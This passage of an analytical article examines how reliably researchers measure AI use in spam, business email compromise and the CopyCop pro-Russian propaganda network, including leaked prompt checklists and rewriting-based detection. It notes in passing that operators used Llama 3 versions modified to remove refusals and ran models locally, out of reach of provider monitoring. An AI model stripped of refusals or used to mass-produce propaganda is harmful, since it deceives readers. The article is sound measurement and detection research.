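Spammers also use LLMs to produce many versions of the same message. Two of the three examples that Barracuda published appear to be rewordings of one spam email. Barracuda compares this to A/B testing, in which marketers send different versions of an advertisement to see which works best.

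Counting every version separately measures AI's share of messages, which can be very different from its share of senders. If 10 campaigns use an LLM and send 1,000 reworded emails each, while 90 human-written campaigns send 107 each, AI accounts for 51% of the emails but only 10% of the campaigns.

The usual way of removing duplicates can inflate estimates of AI use. Suppose one spammer sends 500 identical emails that a person wrote, and another sends 500 LLM rewordings of a single email. The AI share of messages is 50%. If an analyst deletes exact duplicates, one human email and 500 AI emails remain, and the AI share rises to 99.8%. To avoid this, the analyst has to group emails that make the same offer in different words or link to the same site.

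#### Polishing or writing

The emails the detectors flagged were more formal, had fewer grammatical errors and used more sophisticated language than the rest, but conveyed about as much urgency. Hao and colleagues concluded that attackers use LLMs to polish their emails.

Part of this result follows from the method. If a detector responds to formal, correct English, the emails it flags will be more formal and correct than the others, whoever wrote them. The finding about urgency is more informative, because there is less reason to think that detectors select for urgency. But it doesn't show that people wrote the first drafts, because if a spammer asks an LLM to write an email about an unpaid invoice from scratch, the LLM will probably make it urgent too.

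Following the same senders over time could help distinguish text that AI polished from text it generated. If a sender's offer and structure stay the same but the grammar improves, polishing is the more likely explanation. Without such a comparison, the evidence doesn't support calling the text "generated". Columbia Engineering describes the BEC result more cautiously, saying that 14% of attacks "showed signs of AI use".

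#### Why BEC scored lower

The study found that AI appeared in bulk spam before it appeared in BEC. Cidon's comments on deepfakes would suggest the reverse order if they also applied to writing. He told Columbia Magazine that criminals usually try new technologies first in high-end attacks, which justify the extra time and investment.

One explanation is that an LLM saves the most work for someone who needs thousands of versions of an email. In BEC, according to Cidon, criminals often break into a company's network first and study its finances, reporting lines and current deals. Writing a short request for a wire transfer is a small part of that work, so an LLM saves them little effort.

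The other explanation is that the detector catches less of the AI text in BEC, where messages are often short and imitate a particular person. If it caught 90% of the AI text in spam and 25% in BEC, with no false positives, the true AI shares would be 57% and 56%. The study is therefore better evidence that AI use is common in spam than that it is rarer in BEC.

The figures are also old for this field. They describe April 2025, and in February 2026 Cidon said he suspected scammers had since begun using AI for new kinds of deception.

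### Ordinary email as a baseline

Colleagues and customers use LLMs too, so the value of AI detection to a spam filter depends on how common AI text is in abusive email compared with ordinary email. Barracuda acknowledged this legitimate use in a 2024 post and asked whether AI text was more likely to be spam or phishing. It answered that AI detection might help a filter because LLMs can write persuasive spam and targeted attacks. But LLMs can also write persuasive legitimate email, so this ability doesn't show that AI text is more common in abusive email.

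Mimecast's *How ChatGPT Upended Email* (2024) comes closest to a baseline. Mimecast, another email security company, ran a detector on a monthly sample of 2,000 benign and malicious emails from January 2022 to March 2025. The share flagged as AI-written rose after ChatGPT's release and reached up to 10% in a single month.

The next table shows how many times as common AI text would be in abusive email as in ordinary email, based on the shares Hao and colleagues reported.

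| AI share of ordinary email | Spam (51%) | BEC (14%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.2 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 1.7 | 0.5 |

If LLMs write 10% of ordinary email, AI style is a useful but weak sign of spam and almost no sign of BEC. For example, if one email in 1,000 is BEC, about 1.4 in 1,000 LLM-written emails would be BEC. If ordinary users continue to adopt LLMs and BEC senders don't, an email in AI style will eventually be less likely than average to be BEC.

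Mimecast's 10% figure is shaky, though. The company trained its detector on 70,000 of its own emails, which it labelled human-written, and 17,000 emails that it generated with five LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The emails labelled human-written included both historical and current ones. People may have used ChatGPT to write some of the current emails, and training the detector to classify those as human-written would make it miss similar ones. Mimecast lists test sets of the same sizes as its training sets, so it may have tested the detector on the emails it was trained on rather than on unfamiliar ones.

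Mimecast's post gives no error rates, and even small ones would change the estimate. If the detector flagged 10% of emails and its false positive rate was 5%, the AI share would be at least 5%. At a false positive rate of 8%, the minimum would be about 2%. The 10% was also the highest of 39 monthly figures, so it is a poor estimate of a typical month. With a sample of 2,000 emails, a monthly figure of 10% could be off by more than one percentage point by chance alone.

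The two companies' figures can still be checked against each other. If a tenth of Mimecast's sample was spam and AI wrote 51% of it, spam would account for 5.1 of the 10 percentage points of AI-written email, and the AI share of the other email would be about 5%. If a fifth was spam, spam alone would account for slightly more than the full 10%, leaving no AI use in ordinary email, which is hard to believe. So either Mimecast's sample contained little spam, or the companies' detectors or customers differ substantially. Running one detector on the spam and ordinary email of the same customers in the same months would settle this.

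Mimecast also published the 30 most common words in malicious emails that it had classified as LLM-written. It took phrases such as "I hope this message finds you well" and "Thank you for your time" as further confirmation that LLMs had written the emails. But the detector had already selected these emails, so the phrases mostly show what it tends to flag. They were also common in business letters long before ChatGPT. Mimecast could have tested this evidence by counting how often the phrases appeared in its malicious emails from early 2022.

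Its advice to analysts is easier to defend than the confirmation. It suggests that they look for such phrases in messages from people who don't normally use them, and consider them alongside known threat patterns. A colleague's sudden change of style is a reason to check a payment request, whatever caused the change.

### The claim that AI supports 80% of social engineering

*Threat Landscape 2025*, a report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, gives a much higher figure. AutoSPF, an email authentication company, quotes a sentence from it stating that AI-supported phishing "reportedly" made up more than 80% of observed social engineering. The word "reportedly" indicates that ENISA was passing on a figure rather than presenting its own measurement, and the quoted sentence names no dataset or detection method.

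It is also unclear what the 80% is a share of. Social engineering includes phone calls, fake text messages and impersonation on social media as well as phishing emails. If phishing makes up 85% of social engineering, AI would have to support more than 94% of all phishing for AI-supported phishing to exceed 80% of the total. More plausibly, someone calculated a share of phishing and a later writer applied it to social engineering generally.

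"AI-supported" is also broader than "AI-written". It could cover using an LLM to translate the email, a program to pick the targets or an image generator to make a logo. The 80% figure could therefore be correct even if AI wrote the text of far fewer messages. An analyst can't test the claim with surface features, because many of these uses don't affect the wording.

AutoSPF's page also repeats figures from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach 2025*, according to which 16% of breaches involved AI-powered attacks. The most common type was AI-generated phishing, at 37%. If the 37% is a share of the AI-powered breaches, AI phishing played a part in about 6% of all breaches. This doesn't refute the 80%, since few phishing attempts lead to a breach and victims may not recognise AI. The 80%, the 51% and the 6% describe different populations, so they aren't interchangeable.

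### Propaganda: the CopyCop articles

The most detailed evidence on propaganda comes from a single campaign. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that imitated news outlets. The sites belonged to CopyCop, a network that spreads material for Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation. VIGINUM, France's agency for monitoring foreign digital interference, and Insikt Group, the research team at the security company Recorded Future, exposed the sites in 2025.

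Both organisations had already concluded that AI produced the articles, so the study can show how a known AI campaign worked, but not how common AI is in propaganda. The sample contains only articles that were still online while the sites were disappearing. The study compares these with 2,385 human-written articles from the mainstream French press, on similar topics and from the same twelve months.

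#### Leaked instructions

The researchers used an LLM, Qwen3.6-35B, to search each article for text that the operators had left in by accident. It found such text in 238 articles (9%), across 50 of the 84 sites.

| Kind of trace | Articles | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the task | 115 | A note that the original article does not mention President Macron |
| Assumed identity | 81 | A claim to be an expert with over 30 years of experience, mostly on one website |
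| English in a French article | 42 | An English summary, or sentences that switch language halfway |

The most revealing trace was a ten-point checklist at the top of an article about Jeffrey Epstein, in which the model had listed whether it followed each instruction. It had been told to rewrite an article in French, remove references to other media, condemn Macron and Zelensky, and talk positively about Putin. The model marked an instruction about France's economic problems as not applicable because the original article had not mentioned them.

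The checklist is stronger evidence than any detector could provide. It shows that an LLM rewrote an existing article and which political slant the operator wanted. It also gives researchers the prompt, or at least a good part of it, which they lack for nearly all abusive text.

The count of 50 sites is less secure. Icard and colleagues did not check the leak detector against human judgments, and they report no results for it on the mainstream articles, which would have served as a negative control. If it wrongly found a trace in 2% of articles, that would account for about 53 of the 238. At that rate, a site with 25 articles, the median, would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so false alarms alone could put roughly a third of the 84 sites on the list. Some of the English traces are also doubtful. "Subscribe to get the latest posts sent to your email" is standard wording in blogging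 software, so it may have come from the website itself.

Counting leaks also misses most AI text. If VIGINUM and Insikt Group are right and AI produced all 2,646 articles, about one article in eleven contained a visible trace. Multiplying the number of leaks in another campaign by eleven would not reliably estimate its AI text, because the ratio depends on how carefully the operators check their output. It varied even within CopyCop, where one website produced most of the assumed identities.

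#### What the surface features show

On average, 11% of the sentences in the CopyCop articles contained a quotation, compared with 32% in mainstream press articles. The CopyCop articles were also vaguer, more subjective and more negative, and they became more negative towards the end.

These differences can't be attributed to AI alone, because the two collections also differ in purpose and publisher. An earlier collection of propaganda that VIGINUM identified in 2023 had similar weaknesses. Annotators judged that 35% of its articles cited adequate sources, compared with 80% of mainstream articles. Inadequate sourcing may therefore be a sign of propaganda, whether a person or AI wrote it.

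The checklist's instruction not to mention other media is a more specific explanation for the lack of quotations. If another operator told the same model to quote three experts in every article, frequent quotations would be the sign of AI use instead.

Icard and colleagues also treat repeated sentences as a sign of AI generation. After they removed duplicates, nearly 10% of the CopyCop articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the press articles. This is good evidence that the articles were mass-produced, but only weak evidence that an LLM wrote them. Human propagandists can copy and paste, and one of the leaked instructions was to make the text different from the original. An LLM that followed such an instruction for each article would be less likely to repeat whole sentences than a person working quickly.

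#### Rewriting tests

To find out which model the operators had used, the researchers applied RAIDAR, a detection method that relies on rewriting. When an LLM rewrites a text, it tends to change AI text less than human text, presumably because AI text already matches its preferences. The method measures the change with the score

$$\text{similarity}(t_1,t_2) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{lev}(t_1,t_2)}{\max(|t_1|,|t_2|)},$$

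where $\mathrm{lev}$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, and $|t|$ is the length of a text. If a 1,000-character article needs 300 such changes to become its rewritten version of the same length, the score is 0.7.

Seven models each rewrote every article with seven prompts, such as "Polish this text in French". Insikt Group had named three models from Meta's Llama 3 family as the most likely source of the CopyCop articles. All three changed those articles less than the press articles, as expected under this method if one of them wrote the CopyCop articles.

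Mistral and the related Zephyr, which nobody had suspected, showed the same pattern, and it was strongest for Mistral. Qwen showed no significant difference. Gemma changed the human-written mainstream press articles less, so an analyst who had used only Gemma would have concluded that AI wrote them.

Icard and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that Llama 3 was involved and a hint that Mistral models were too. The evidence for either is modest, because the difference between the two collections explained only about 2% of the variation between articles, averaged over the models. The study also had no human-written propaganda for comparison, and a short, vague article with few quotations may need fewer changes when a model rewrites it, whoever wrote the original. Running the seven models on propaganda from before ChatGPT would test this, but rewriting about 5,000 articles took each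 model an average of 95 hours on a specialised processor.

The researchers argue that the leaks, the repetition and the rewriting tests are independent pieces of evidence that are hard to explain any other way. Their conclusion is almost certainly right, but it depends mostly on the leaks. If the operators had removed them, a sceptic could have attributed the other results to careless human propagandists.

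#### News sites more widely

Studying a known campaign doesn't show how many other sites use AI. *Machine-made media* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2024), cited by Icard and colleagues, examined a broader set of news sites and documented a sharp rise in synthetic articles after ChatGPT's release, particularly on misinformation and low-credibility websites.

That design is better suited to measuring a trend because it includes sites that nobody had selected for suspected AI use. However, an AI-written article on an unreliable site isn't necessarily propaganda. The owner may be rewriting celebrity news to sell advertising. Comparing mainstream and unreliable sites also requires a separate false positive rate for each group, since small sites may use more templates and recycled text.

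### Evidence that does not depend on style

Other evidence of AI use doesn't depend on interpreting sentence length or word choice. It often establishes individual cases with more certainty than a detector can, but it is much less useful for estimating how common they are.

Chatbot text left by mistake in published articles or emails identifies careless users. A chatbot's refusal on a scam website would be strong evidence that the operator had asked a chatbot for help, though a person may have written the rest of the page. But searching for refusals would miss some of the most determined abusers. Two of the three models on Insikt Group's list were versions of Llama 3 that other developers had modified to remove refusals, so their output would contain no refusals to find.

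**AI companies' reports** on banned accounts can reveal uses that leave no trace in the final text. A company can see a scammer's requests, but it usually can't see what the scammer does with the output. A user might send a single template to 100,000 people, or request 10,000 posts and publish none of them. The number of banned networks could also rise because the company has improved its monitoring.

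These reports have a more basic gap, because AI companies cannot monitor models that abusers run on their own computers. According to Insikt Group, the CopyCop network ran its models this way, so no AI company had an account to ban or prompts to read. If abusers move from commercial chatbots to models they can download, the number of banned accounts could fall while AI use grows.

Criminals' conversations show interest in using AI and sometimes actual use. Sophos, a cybersecurity company, saw a few criminals exchange advice on using GPT models for phishing emails and spam text messages. These examples show that some criminals were trying this, but not how many.

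Seized computers could come closest to showing how often gangs use LLMs. If police recover both a gang's chatbot history and its sent messages, they can match drafts to messages and count how many involved an LLM. That rate might not hold for other gangs, because police don't seize computers from a random sample of them.

In principle, researchers could combine these sources to estimate the total number of networks that use AI. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching, marking and releasing some animals and then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If 40 networks appear in company reports, 30 appear in leaked text and 12 appear in both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12, or 100.

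The calculation assumes that appearing on one list doesn't affect the chance of appearing on the other. Careless operators are likely to appear on both, which makes the estimated total too low. Operators who run their own models can appear only among the leaks, which raises the estimate for commercial users but leaves other hidden users uncounted. Even if the total of 100 were correct, it would not give the prevalence, because nobody knows how many networks exist.

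Independent evidence of AI use is useful for testing detectors. Icard and colleagues have released the CopyCop articles, so other researchers can take those with unmistakable traces of AI, delete the traces and see how many a detector still catches. If it caught 80 of 115, its sensitivity would be about 70%, with a margin of roughly eight points either way. This would test the detector on real propaganda written with the operators' own prompts, which is better than testing it on texts that researchers generate themselves. Other campaigns may use different models or edit more carefully, so the test would have to include several campaigns before anyone used the result to estimate how much propaganda involves AI.
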